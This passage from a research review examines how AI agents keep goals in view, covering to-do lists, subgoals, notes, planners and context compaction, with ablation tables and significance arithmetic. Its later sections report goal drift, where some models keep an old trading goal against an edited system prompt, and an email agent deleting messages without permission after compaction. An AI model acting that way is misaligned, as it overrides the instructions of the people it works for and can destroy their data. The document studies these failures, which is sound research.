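In the other conditions, the agent kept its standard plan and received advice as it worked. Some agents received advice from the stronger model every five steps. In a system the researchers call LivePlan, agents received this advice only when fixed rules detected trouble, such as a repeated action or an attempt to submit an untested patch. The researchers also tested a version that sent ready-made messages without a second model. The table gives the share of Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro that each agent solved.

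| What the agent received | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard plan only | 21.8% | 13.2% | 52.5% |
| New plan from a stronger model | 18.8% | 18.2% | 50.4% |
| Ready-made messages when rules detected trouble | 25.0% | 18.9% | 54.2% |
| Advice from a stronger model every five steps | 28.8% | 26.1% | 54.5% |
| Advice from a stronger model when rules detected trouble | 34.1% | 28.4% | 58.0% |

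The new plan made two of the three agents slightly worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash had solved one task with the standard plan, but the new plan included an instruction to write code in a file that did not exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and finished without a patch. Frequent advice could also mislead an agent. At step 10 of another run, DeepSeek-V3 had the faulty code open when the advisor wrongly concluded that the agent had not found the bug. DeepSeek-V3 went on exploring for five more steps, and by the time better advice arrived it had decided to stop.

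In both cases, an agent followed recent text that was wrong about the task, though another model had written that text. Much of the benefit in the last two rows may come from the stronger model's knowledge of programming. The ready-made messages avoid that problem, and they raised success by 1.7 to 5.8 points. The smallest gain is about four tasks, which could easily be chance.

All three agents did better with advice given when the rules detected trouble than with advice given on a fixed schedule. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) similarly argues that a memory system has to decide both what to store and when a stored fact should affect the agent's next action. It proposes a separate memory process that issues reminders. Most to-do lists don't time reminders this way, since the agent rewrites the list whenever it finishes an item.

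### Agents that write the goal at every turn

In *StateAct* (Rozanov and Rei, 2024), the agent itself restates its goal. *StateAct* builds on ReAct, a common agent design in which the model writes a short thought before each action. The agent first writes its goal and then its current state, such as where it is and what it is carrying. In a simulated kitchen, for instance, it writes that the goal is to put a clean tomato in the fridge, that it is at the second countertop and that it is holding nothing. Then it writes a thought and picks up the tomato. The agent learns this format from worked examples in its prompt.

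The researchers tested StateAct in three text simulations. ALFWorld has 134 household tasks of up to 50 steps, WebShop has 100 shopping tasks of up to 15 steps, and TextCraft has 100 crafting tasks of up to 40 steps. With GPT-3.5, StateAct completed 77% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 64% for ReAct.

That comparison combines the effects of the goal line and the state. An ablation separates them by adding the goal line to four versions of the agent. The table shows average success across five open models from the Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, first without the goal line and then with it.

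| What else the agent writes before acting | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% → 63% | 19% → 24% | 27% → 26% |
| Thought | 58% → 65% | 26% → 18% | 23% → 30% |
| State | 51% → 56% | 31% → 29% | 22% → 21% |
| State and thought | 58% → 66% | 18% → 28% | 34% → 31% |

The goal line helped in every ALFWorld comparison. In WebShop it helped twice and hurt twice, and in TextCraft it helped once and hurt slightly three times. The benefit was clearest in the longest tasks, as the attention hypothesis predicts, but there was no consistent benefit in TextCraft, whose tasks can last nearly as long.

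Averages over five models can also mislead. On ALFWorld, the complete StateAct agent beat ReAct by about 8 points on average, but nearly all of that gain came from Qwen-7B, the smallest model, which rose from 10% to 46%. Qwen-32B rose from 89% to 90%, and Gemma-27B fell from 71% to 68%. The gains from the goal line may be just as uneven.

Rozanov and Rei also credit the goal line with shortening runs, but its effect was small in their GPT-3.5 results. Removing the goal line from the full agent lengthened the average ALFWorld run from 19.1 steps to 20.1, while removing the state lengthened it to 22.5 and removing the thought lengthened it to 23.8.

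They also report that the full agent succeeded in four of its six runs that lasted 40 to 50 steps, while ReAct succeeded in none of its 24. But an agent that gets stuck keeps going until it reaches the limit, so the longest runs include many failures. The two agents also may have had different tasks in those runs.

A later experiment found no benefit from restating the goal alone. *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of written reasoning on the 134 ALFWorld tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The agent succeeded on 21.6% of tasks when it wrote nothing before acting and on 20.9% when it wrote only the goal, a difference of one task. Writing the state and the goal raised success to 29.9%, about the same as ReAct.

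Success reached 60.5% when the prompt instead asked the agent to reflect on its state in relation to the goal. An agent that had found a spray bottle, for example, would note that this brought it closer to putting the bottle on the toilet. The version with separate state and goal contained much the same information, so the gain seems to have come from comparing the state with the goal. Stronger models gained less. GPT-4o rose from 85.1% with ReAct to 93.3%, and Llama 3.1 70B from 81.3% to 83.6%.

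For the export button, this suggests that asking whether the exported file meets the user's request would help more than writing "add an export button" again. It also means that a to-do list, whatever its position or wording, could fail because the agent copies it out without checking its work against it.

Neither experiment provides much evidence about entrenchment. An ALFWorld goal is a single short sentence that an agent can copy almost word for word, so restating it should lose little. The models are also old, and newer ones may restate the goal unprompted.

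### A three-way comparison

None of these experiments tests the agent's wording of a request against the user's. A decisive experiment would use tasks with several explicit constraints that a program can check, like the three in the export example. The agent would read the request and write a to-do list. The researchers would then copy the run and continue it under three conditions.

In each condition, the harness would remove the agent's list from the context. Every five steps, it would add a block of text at the end of the context and remove the previous block. The block would be neutral text that doesn't mention the goal in the first condition, the agent's own list in the second, and the user's exact words in the third. All three blocks would be the same length, with neutral filler where necessary, and the original request would stay at the beginning of the context.

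The researchers would need to score the constraints on the list separately from those it omits. If recitation helps attention, agents in the second and third conditions should follow the listed constraints more often than agents in the first. If it causes entrenchment, agents that see their own list should break the omitted constraints more often than agents that see neutral text. The third condition would show whether the user's wording prevents these violations.

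Copying the run matters because agents may leave out the constraints they find hardest to follow. Copies let the researchers compare the same omitted constraint in the same task under all three conditions.

Such an experiment would also need many runs. If agents broke an omitted constraint 10% of the time with neutral text and 20% with their own list, researchers would need about 200 independent runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

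## Ablations that remove to-do lists, notes or planners

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of an agent and measure what changes. In the most direct ablation of a to-do list, the weakest of four models solved far fewer coding tasks without the list, while the three stronger models did about as well or slightly better. Most other ablations remove several things at once, or remove a planner whose output the agent may read only once, so they provide more evidence about planning than about restating goals.

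### A subgoal that the agent keeps or rewrites

*LocalLSTC* (Li, Paik and Sui, 2026) describes an agent that operates a desktop computer using a small model on the user's own hardware. At every step, the model receives the user's task, a screenshot and the current subgoal, which is the model's own description of the stage it has reached. It can write "continue" to keep that subgoal or write a new one. On average, it kept a subgoal for two or three steps.

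In the ablation, the model no longer saw its previous subgoal and had to write a new one at every call, though it still saw the record of its earlier actions. The test used Qwen3.5-9B on 369 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of work in real Linux applications. The success rate fell from 47.6%, the average of two runs, to 38.0% in a single run. Steps per task rose from 26.1 to 29.6, tokens from 252,000 to 277,000, and time from 390 seconds to 554. Of the seven components the researchers removed one at a time, this one caused the largest loss.

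The agent therefore did worse when it restated its subgoal more often. The harm seems to have come from writing the subgoal again without seeing the earlier version, rather than from recitation itself, because the full agent also read a subgoal at every step. An agent that rewrites a to-do list usually has the previous copy in its context, so it is less likely to have this problem.

Some of the loss may arise because the harness also uses the subgoal to manage the run. It treats a new subgoal as a move to the next stage, which clears old warnings and can trigger a summary of the history. It also detects a stall only while the subgoal stays the same. With a new subgoal at every call, the agent probably also lost much of the protection that warnings and stall detection provide. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their ablations include such indirect effects.

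Both versions of the agent read the user's request at every step, so the experiment does not show whether a subgoal helps an agent remember the request. In one successful run, the user asked the agent to fill the blank cells in part of a spreadsheet and leave everything else alone. Unlike the list in the export example, the subgoal kept both the range and the prohibition. The researchers chose this run as an illustration, though.

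A comparison with four other agents, all using the same model, gives little evidence that the subgoal keeps the agent at the right stage. A second model labelled the failures in every run. LocalLSTC lost track of its stage or left out a requirement in 18.2% of tasks, compared with 10% to 12% for three of the other agents and 36.3% for the fourth. Its clearest advantage was that it stopped without enough evidence of success in only 26.6% of tasks, compared with 47% to 65% for the others. These agents differ in many ways, and one that stops early has less time to lose track of its stage.

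### A to-do list on coding and terminal tasks

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, came closest to testing recitation by itself. Their harness prompts the agent to write a plan on its first turn and gives it a tool for updating the plan. On every later turn, the harness appends the current plan to the model's input and keeps no old copies, so the agent reads its own words late in the context.

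For the ablation, the researchers removed the tool, the planning instructions, the reminder and the repeated plan without replacing them. The user's full request stayed at the start of the context. They tested three sizes of the Nemotron-3 model, with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, and Mistral-Medium-3.5, with 128 billion. Each agent attempted the 500 bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, apparently once per setting. The table shows success and average cost per task, first with the plan and then without it.

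| Model | SWE-bench success | SWE-bench cost | Terminal-Bench success | Terminal-Bench cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% → 13.6% | $0.09 → $0.02 | 13.5% → 9.0% | $0.14 → $0.08 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% → 46.6% | $0.34 → $0.25 | 28.1% → 28.1% | $0.28 → $0.38 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% → 67.8% | $2.33 → $3.31 | 44.9% → 46.1% | $2.43 → $2.52 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% → 69.0% | $3.14 → $4.65 | 37.1% → 39.3% | $2.22 → $3.71 |

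Only the smallest model's loss on SWE-bench was statistically significant, and goal drift doesn't seem to explain it. Without the plan, 68.6% of that model's runs ended before it had edited a file, usually while it was still looking for the relevant code, compared with 27.8% with the plan. Runs with the plan also averaged almost four times as many turns. The plan seems to have kept the model from stopping early, and a simple rule against finishing before the first edit might have done the same. For the 120B model, the share of runs with no edit was instead higher with the plan, at 24.4% compared with 15.6% without it.

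The two strongest models took about a quarter fewer turns on SWE-bench when they had the plan, which cut their costs by about 30%. They saved turns mostly by running fewer checks after editing the code. The plan helped these models mainly by showing them when the work was finished.

The researchers tested the plan only with a context window of 128,000 tokens, the largest of the four sizes in the study. A window of 32,000 tokens would have forced far more compaction and might have made the plan more useful. The agents also had little reason to drift, since each task had a single goal that never changed.

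In the same study, some versions of the harness moved old tool output out of the context and gave the agent a tool to retrieve it. In 36 of the 64 settings with this tool, no agent ever used it. An agent could also leave a plan file unread if the file stays on disk until the agent asks for it, though a plan file may be easier to remember than old tool output.

### Notes and other records of progress

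Notes mostly store facts, and there is fairly good evidence that this helps. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) tested an agent on 241 tasks in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments. The harness kept a record of the agent's observations and progress and showed it to the model. In one run, the researchers hid this record from the model, although the harness still used it to check actions. The number of tasks in which the agent made at least three observations whose results it already knew rose from 14 to 48. The record reduced repeated work, but this measure does not show whether it kept the agent on its goal.

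*UltraCUA* (2025) reports a much smaller effect from written memory. A computer-use model trained on examples in which the agent tracks its state in blocks of text succeeded on 27.0% of tasks, while a version trained without those blocks succeeded on 25.4%. The ablation changed what the model learned, so it doesn't show how an already trained agent would perform if a developer removed its notes.

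The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a more elaborate note tool for agents that use desktop and web applications. The agent can record facts, constraints, decisions, corrections, precautions and checkpoints, and replace outdated notes. The harness stores the notes separately from its compaction summary and can show them to the model at later steps. In one example, the agent notes the total of a company's overdue invoices before leaving the spreadsheet, because it will need the figure for a report.

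With a category for constraints, the export agent might write down the rule about email addresses, but it would still choose which constraints to record. NorthCUA's before-and-after comparisons reflect changes in the model's training, so its higher scores are not evidence that the note tool helps.

### Recitation removed together with other reminders

*Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use*, a paper from Huawei, cites Ji's recitation as the model for its repeated briefing. Its ablation turned off the briefing together with the notice of remaining actions, the reminder to save, the reminder to stop looking and act, and the system that warns about repeated failures and then blocks them. The ablation also changed how many screenshots the agent could see. The full agent saw the latest three, one ablated version saw only the latest, and another saw them all.

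The researchers ran each version once, using Claude Opus 5, on 93 OSWorld tasks that involve several applications, chosen because they expected the largest losses there. The full agent scored 83.19 points out of 93, counting partial credit. The version with one screenshot scored 77.08, a loss of 6.6 percentage points, and the version with all screenshots scored 78.08, a loss of 5.5.

Any of the changes could have caused these losses. In the version with one screenshot, seven runs reached the 100-action limit, compared with two for the full agent. A missing budget notice or screenshot would explain that at least as well as a missing briefing. The briefing contains rules about the software and findings about the machine rather than a list of steps. The team acknowledges that the ablation cannot separate the effect of the reminders from that of the screenshots.

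### Removing a planner

Removing a planner often causes larger losses, but a planner does much more than repeat a goal. In Xia, Yao and colleagues' *AblateCell* (2026), an agent reproduces published models of how cells respond to genetic changes and then runs ablations on them. Its planner breaks each job into subtasks and writes instructions for a separate coding agent, including file paths, code patterns and expected outputs.

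Xia and colleagues replaced the planner and coding agent with a single agent that did both jobs. Across three code repositories, success fell from 88.9% to 65.4%, cost rose from $6.30 to $9.80, and time rose from 45 minutes to 52. They attribute the worse results to trouble managing the context and to repeated trial and error. The change removed the planner's detailed instructions, the division of labour and the coding agent's separate context, so the result doesn't show whether rereading a plan helps.

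The overall success rate is the product of the rate for reproducing a model and the rate for running the ablations, which also makes the drop look larger. If each rate had fallen from about 94% to 81%, a loss of 13 points, the product would have fallen from about 89% to 65%.

*AgentForge* (2026) describes a team of agents that fixes software bugs. The researchers removed its planner and tested the rest on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of bug reports. The success rate fell nearly to that of a single agent, which had scored 26 points below the full team in the main experiment. But they describe what remained as a single unstructured coding step, so the ablation may have removed more than the plan.

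The Huawei team also tested its agent without the preparation stage, which produces the briefing and selects rules about the software. On 50 tasks, the score fell from 50 to 47. Two of the lost tasks depended on conventions that those rules cover, such as which folder "the current directory" refers to. In these cases the agent lacked knowledge that repeating its goal would not have supplied.

### How large a difference has to be

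Many of these differences are small enough to be chance. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks and researchers run it twice on 50 tasks. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference in success is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = √0.0064 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points

In a 50-task ablation, losing three tasks lowers the score by 6 points, which is less than one standard error. The difference would have to reach about 16 points, or eight tasks, to be significant at the usual 5% level. Ablations of this size are not unusual. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025), for example, used 50 randomly selected problems from SWE-bench Verified for its ablations.

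The table applies the same calculation to the main results. It treats every comparison as two single runs.

| Study | What the researchers removed | Tasks | Change in success | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Plan, Nemotron-3 30B, SWE-bench | 500 | −11.6 points | 2.5 |
| Fan and colleagues | Plan, Nemotron-3 550B, SWE-bench | 500 | +2.0 points | 3.0 |
| Fan and colleagues | Plan, Nemotron-3 30B, Terminal-Bench | 89 | −4.5 points | 4.7 |
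| Li and colleagues | Persistent subgoal | 369 | −9.6 points | 3.6 |
| *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* | Briefing, other reminders and normal screenshot window | 93 | −5.5 to −6.6 points | 5.0 |

The losses for the smallest Nemotron model on SWE-bench and for the persistent subgoal are too large to dismiss as noise. The other results in the table are compatible with no effect, and so is UltraCUA's gain of 1.6 points, which would be about half a standard error on a benchmark of 360 tasks.

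Researchers can do better by comparing the two versions task by task and counting only the tasks whose outcome changed, because both versions attempt the same tasks and many outcomes will match. In the Huawei team's test of the preparation stage, three outcomes changed, all for the worse. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. Passing the 5% test would take six changes in one direction and none in the other. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because the full agent had solved all 50 tasks, so any second run could only tie or do worse.

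Fan and colleagues used this kind of test for their eight comparisons and still found only one significant effect of planning. The list may nevertheless have made a difference to the stronger models. For the 550B model on SWE-bench, the simpler calculation gives a 95% interval for the effect of planning that runs from a loss of nearly 8 points to a gain of nearly 4. Detecting a true difference of 2 points with 80% probability would take almost 9,000 independent tasks per condition.

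For the three stronger models, removing the list raised success in five of six comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. Five changes would all go the same way by chance one time in sixteen. But the comparisons share tasks, so they are not really independent, and the results are only weak evidence that the list does harm.

### What completion scores miss

A completion score depends on what the benchmark checks. SWE-bench, for example, counts a bug as fixed when the relevant tests pass. An agent can pass those tests and still violate a constraint that its to-do list omitted, so removing the list could make such violations more or less common without changing the score.

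This makes the shorter runs of the stronger models harder to judge. Fan and colleagues regard the checks that disappeared as redundant, and for these benchmarks they mostly were. In the export example, though, an agent that reopens the finished file to check it may notice the email column, which it would miss if it stopped after ticking off the last item on its list.

An agent can also carefully check its work against a misreading of the request. In a Huawei test, the user asked an agent to make uppercase text in a document lowercase. The agent converted only passages written entirely in capitals, then opened the saved file and confirmed the change. The benchmark required every letter to be lowercase, so the agent failed the task. This mistake doesn't depend on a to-do list, but if the agent had written its reading of the task in one, the same check would have seemed to show success.

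Scoring each requirement separately would reveal more. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of longer tasks with several linked requirements, NorthCUA's largest model earned 66.8% of the available credit but completed only 30.6% of tasks in full. NorthCUA's evaluator also rates side effects, such as unrequested changes, separately from completion. An ablation that removed the to-do list and used both kinds of score could distinguish an agent that does less of the job from one that does the job but breaks a rule.

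In LocalLSTC, when the agent tries to stop, the same model, working from a separate prompt, compares the result with the user's original task and the current subgoal. This check rejected at least one attempt to stop in 32.1% of tasks, which gives a rough idea of how often the agent wrongly treats a task as finished. Some rejections were probably mistaken, because the prompt requires a rejection if there is any doubt. Removing the check lowered success by 2.9 points, which is within the noise.

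## Experiments on whether an agent's own text overrides its instructions

To test whether an agent would follow its own text over its instructions, researchers have to make the two disagree. Removing the agent's to-do list only shows whether the agent needs it. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave agents a long transcript of work towards one goal and a system prompt that stated another. These agents kept no to-do lists. A list could come to disagree with the user's request if the agent loses details while repeatedly rewriting it, and several other studies have measured what models lose when they rewrite the same text many times.

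### Taking over from a weaker model

Menon and colleagues reused the trading simulation in which Arike and colleagues had found goal drift. In the main tests, the system prompt told the agent to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders complained about the fund's effect on the environment. The researchers calculated drift from the agent's portfolio at each step:

Drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in suitable stocks − money in unsuitable stocks) ÷ total budget

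An agent with 80% of its budget in suitable stocks and 20% in unsuitable ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. Unlike the original score, this one returns to zero if the agent moves its whole budget into suitable stocks.

The newer models were GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the last two with and without step-by-step reasoning ("thinking"). Each ran the simulation with 10 random seeds. Over 30 steps, none of them drifted apart from minor fluctuations, while GPT-4o mini, which the researchers kept for comparison, did drift.

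The researchers then had each newer model continue, for 10 steps and under the same pressure, a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted towards environmental stocks. The goal in the system prompt was still to maximise profit. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking generally bought more of the wrong stocks. In one run, Qwen3 wrote about "our commitment to sustainability", though its instructions contained no such commitment. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the profit goal.

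All of these continuations start from the same transcript, so the 10 seeds give little evidence of how a different transcript would have affected the models. The transcript also contained more than GPT-4o mini's own text. When an agent drifted, the simulation sent it messages praising the change of direction, and the newer models would have read those too. These models also inherited a portfolio full of unsuitable stocks, which they had to sell to bring their score down.

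Some of the drift came from confusion about selling. According to the system prompt, the budget covered existing investments as well as new money. Without that sentence, GPT-5-mini no longer kept fully to the profit goal, though the other models changed little.

A harder version combined the takeover with a planned change of goal. GPT-4o mini had to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. Ten steps after the switch was due, a newer model took over. Within the next 10 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a drift score of zero. Most of the others recognised that the goal was now profit and spent new money accordingly, but kept the old stocks. Qwen3 did the same in a run without a takeover. It named two holdings as "prime candidates for sale", then kept them because it had no "explicit sell orders". Writing the goal in a to-do list would not have helped agents that had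 already stated it correctly.

The effect was weaker in a second simulation, where the agent ordered the queue in a hospital emergency room and had to put insured patients first, no matter how ill the others were. With five seeds and no change of goal, only Qwen3 still drifted noticeably after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is less ambiguous than managing a portfolio.

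### Changing the goal behind an agent's own transcript

Earlier research suggested that models can recognise their own writing and prefer it to other models' writing. Menon and colleagues therefore expected an agent's own transcript to be especially persuasive. In their goal-reversal test, a model spent 15 steps maximising profit. The researchers then edited the system prompt to ask for low emissions, without sending a message about the change, and the same model continued for 10 more steps. They counted a model as having switched if its average drift from the old profit goal exceeded 0.8 over those steps.

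| Model | After taking over GPT-4o mini's run | After the goal changed in its own run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Kept to its instructions | Switched |
| GPT-5-mini | Kept to its instructions | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Knew the goal, pursued it imperfectly | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Knew the goal, pursued it imperfectly | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Continued the drift | Switched |
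| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Inconsistent | Kept the old goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Continued the drift | Kept the old goal |

This is the best evidence so far that entrenchment can happen. After the edit, the old goal appeared only in the agent's own reasoning and trades and in the messages reacting to them. The system prompt, which should take priority over all of that, now contained the opposite goal. Two of the seven models consistently kept pursuing the old one. In one of these runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued to rank stocks by growth. With thinking turned on, the same model looked at its holdings and wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate". It had in fact been following its earlier instructions, but despite this mistake it went on to follow the current ones.

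A separate test shows that a model can prioritize system messages over user messages and still have trouble departing from its own earlier work. The researchers put a user message asking for low emissions directly after a system prompt asking for profit. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in all 10 runs, and Qwen3 followed it the next most often. The Gemini models mostly followed the user. Qwen3 was therefore better than Gemini at resisting a user who openly contradicted the system prompt, even though it was worse at departing from its own earlier work.

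The goal-reversal test differs from ordinary use in ways that probably make models look worse. Users who change their minds normally say so in a new message at the end of the context. The test instead changed the goal at the very beginning of the context without announcing it, and Menon and colleagues could not tell whether the two models had ignored the new goal or failed to notice it. The pressure on the agent also reversed direction, so during the last 10 steps it was reading complaints about poor returns.

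The experiment also used a transcript rather than a to-do list, so its results may not apply to to-do lists. The two models may have imitated fifteen steps of their own trades, much as Arike and colleagues suspected of older models. A to-do list offers less to imitate but states the goal outright, and the experiment did not separate the effect of imitation from that of a stated goal. The agent's old text was also accurate when written, and became wrong only because the researchers changed the instruction. With a to-do list, the more likely problem is that the agent's wording of the user's request changes while the request stays the same.

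### A simple model of repeated rewriting

Suppose an agent's first to-do list includes a requirement from the user's request, and the agent then rewrites the whole list as it works. Let p be the probability that one rewrite keeps the requirement. If the agent works only from the previous version each time, the requirement survives n rewrites with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.98:

- After 4 rewrites: 0.98⁴ = 0.92
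- After 50 rewrites: 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36

Fifty rewrites is about one for every tool call in a typical Manus task. If the agent instead writes each new version from the user's original request, the latest list includes the requirement with probability 0.98, regardless of the number of earlier versions. The difference grows with the number of requirements. If the export request's three constraints had all been on the first list, the chance that all three would still be there after 50 successive rewrites would be 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 0.05.

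The value 0.98 is only an illustration. The calculation also assumes that p is the same for every rewrite, that losses are independent, that a requirement is either intact or lost, and that a lost requirement never comes back.

That last assumption is reasonable for compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes how Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and other agents build each new summary on the previous one, after the full history has left the context. The assumption is usually wrong for a to-do list before the first compaction, because the agent can still check the user's request.

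Suppose the agent notices a missing requirement and restores it with probability 0.1 at each rewrite. In the long run, losses and repairs balance, and the list includes the requirement with probability 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.02) = 0.83. Even this occasional checking helps more than halving the rate of copying errors, which would raise the probability after 50 rewrites only from 0.36 to 0.61. Checking is also the only fix that could help with the rule about email addresses, because the agent in the export example never wrote it down.

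### Documents and memories that models rewrite

In an early experiment, described in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. In one news story, a lorry driver had to pay a fine after his load of slabs fell off and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, a bus was paying a fine of $50,000. By the fiftieth, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation. On news articles, Llama 3.1 8B lost factual accuracy about 4.5 times as fast when translating through Thai as through French. Copying a list in English is much easier, and current models are much better than those tested, but the example shows that repeated rewriting can reverse a statement's meaning.

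*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 professions. A model made a substantial edit, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by category, and was then told to undo it. If done perfectly, each pair of edits would restore the original document. After 10 pairs, or 20 edits, the average score across all models had fallen by half. The three highest scores were 80.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.5% for GPT-5.4.

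Individual runs declined less steadily than the averages suggest. A model would often return a nearly perfect document several times and then lose 10 points or more in a single pair of edits. These large drops caused about 80% of the total damage. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the best ones mostly kept it but introduced errors.

An altered requirement could be harder to spot than a missing one. If "Keep email addresses out of the file" became "consider leaving out email addresses", a user glancing at the list might miss the change because the item still mentions email. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a case analysis of coding agents, raises a similar concern about compaction summaries, where rewording can change how settled or important something seems and how cautious the agent should be.

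Short to-do lists are probably safer than these documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 kept 91.4% of the content of 1,000-token documents but only 59.9% of 10,000-token ones, and most to-do lists are under 1,000 tokens. Ticking off an item is also far easier than reorganising a ledger. Long specifications and progress files are closer to what Laban and colleagues tested. Giving four GPT models tools to edit files lowered their final scores by 6 points on average, though the harness was basic.

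A single rewrite can also delete most of a text. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, call this context collapse. Their example comes from Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a model keeps a file of useful strategies and rewrites all of it after each task. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps, the file had grown to 18,282 tokens by step 60, and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the file to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model achieved with no file.

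This was one case, and the file held advice about tasks rather than a user's instructions, but the remedy applies to both. Zhang, Hu and colleagues store each piece of advice as a separate item. The model proposes small additions, and ordinary software merges them into the file, so the model never has to reproduce the rest. The newer task trackers in Gemini CLI and Claude Code update one task at a time, so they should also limit this kind of loss.

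In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles that it could already solve without help, and had it write general lessons from them. When the model wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the file. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle, it solved only 10 of the 19 by the tenth round. The researchers suggest that early mistakes in the file shaped the later versions.

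More capable models delayed this decline but did not avoid it. Four coding agents managed their own memory files over 400 steps of similar puzzles. GPT-5.5 started at 78% without a memory, peaked at 80% and ended at 68%. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%. In a related test, agents that could choose whether to condense the original solutions mostly kept them intact, and were twice as accurate as agents that had to condense them. Drawing a general lesson from several puzzles is harder than copying a rule, so these figures can't be applied directly to to-do lists. But they support the simple model's main prediction that rewriting from the source is safer than rewriting from the last version.

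### Rules that disappear from summaries

Two studies tracked explicit rules through repeated compaction. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) placed 20 project constraints in an 88-turn conversation, then alternated between summarising it and adding more work. The summary kept 91% of the constraints after one round and 46% after three. The lost constraints included a client's veto on a particular database and a legal requirement about where to run the software.

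Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, used longer and more realistic tasks. Their agents had to rebuild a command-line program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read. The user's first message set three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. After a compaction, agents could see a rule only if their own summary repeated it. They were explicitly prompted to include constraints that should persist, but their summaries still omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules after the first compaction, 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth.

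The table compares these results, and those of Laban and colleagues, with what the simple model predicts from the loss in the first round.

| Study | What models rewrote | Kept after first round | Kept later | Prediction from first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Facts as First Class Objects* | 20 project constraints | 91% | 46% after 3 rounds | 75% |
| Salle and colleagues | Three task rules | 69% | 36% after 10 rounds | 3% |
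| Laban and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | Work documents | 94% | 72% after 10 pairs of edits | 56% |

The rate of loss changed over time in all three studies, contrary to the assumption that it is constant. In the first study, losses accelerated, perhaps because each round added new work that competed for space in the summary. In the other two, losses slowed. One likely reason is that some requirements are easier to lose than others, and those tend to disappear early. For example, if half of the requirements are never lost and the other half survive each rewrite with probability 0.96, the average survival rate for the first rewrite is 98%. After 50 rewrites, 56% of the requirements remain, whereas a constant survival rate of 98% would leave 36%.

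The number of rules lost also varied widely by model. Summaries from GPT-5.3-Codex were missing an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.3-Codex also compacted much more often than Claude, so the averages for late compactions probably come mostly from the models that lose more rules. Within a single run, the loss may therefore slow down even more than the table shows.

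Summaries also lose some kinds of requirement more often than others. Salle and colleagues studied 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary left out 19% of them. It lost only 6% of the descriptions of features to build (such as "add an export button" in the export example), but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the limits on what the agent could change (such as "leave the database structure unchanged"). The researchers suspect that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task, which doesn't require the prohibitions.

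### When the agent's summary and the user disagree

A missing rule matters only if it changes what the agent does. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The agent was asked to suggest emails for deletion and told "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the same model summarised it, and a scripted user message such as "continue" restarted the work. The agent deleted nothing before this compaction in any of 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them.

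The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%). This is a large difference, although the sessions came from 20 random seeds and so are not fully independent.

Most of these violations look like forgetting, because the user's instruction was no longer in the context. Another condition comes closer to testing entrenchment. The researchers used the same summaries and mailboxes, but the user repeated the constraint in the first message after compaction. The agent deleted emails in 13 sessions instead of 30, but in those 13 it broke the constraint while the user's recent instruction was in its context.

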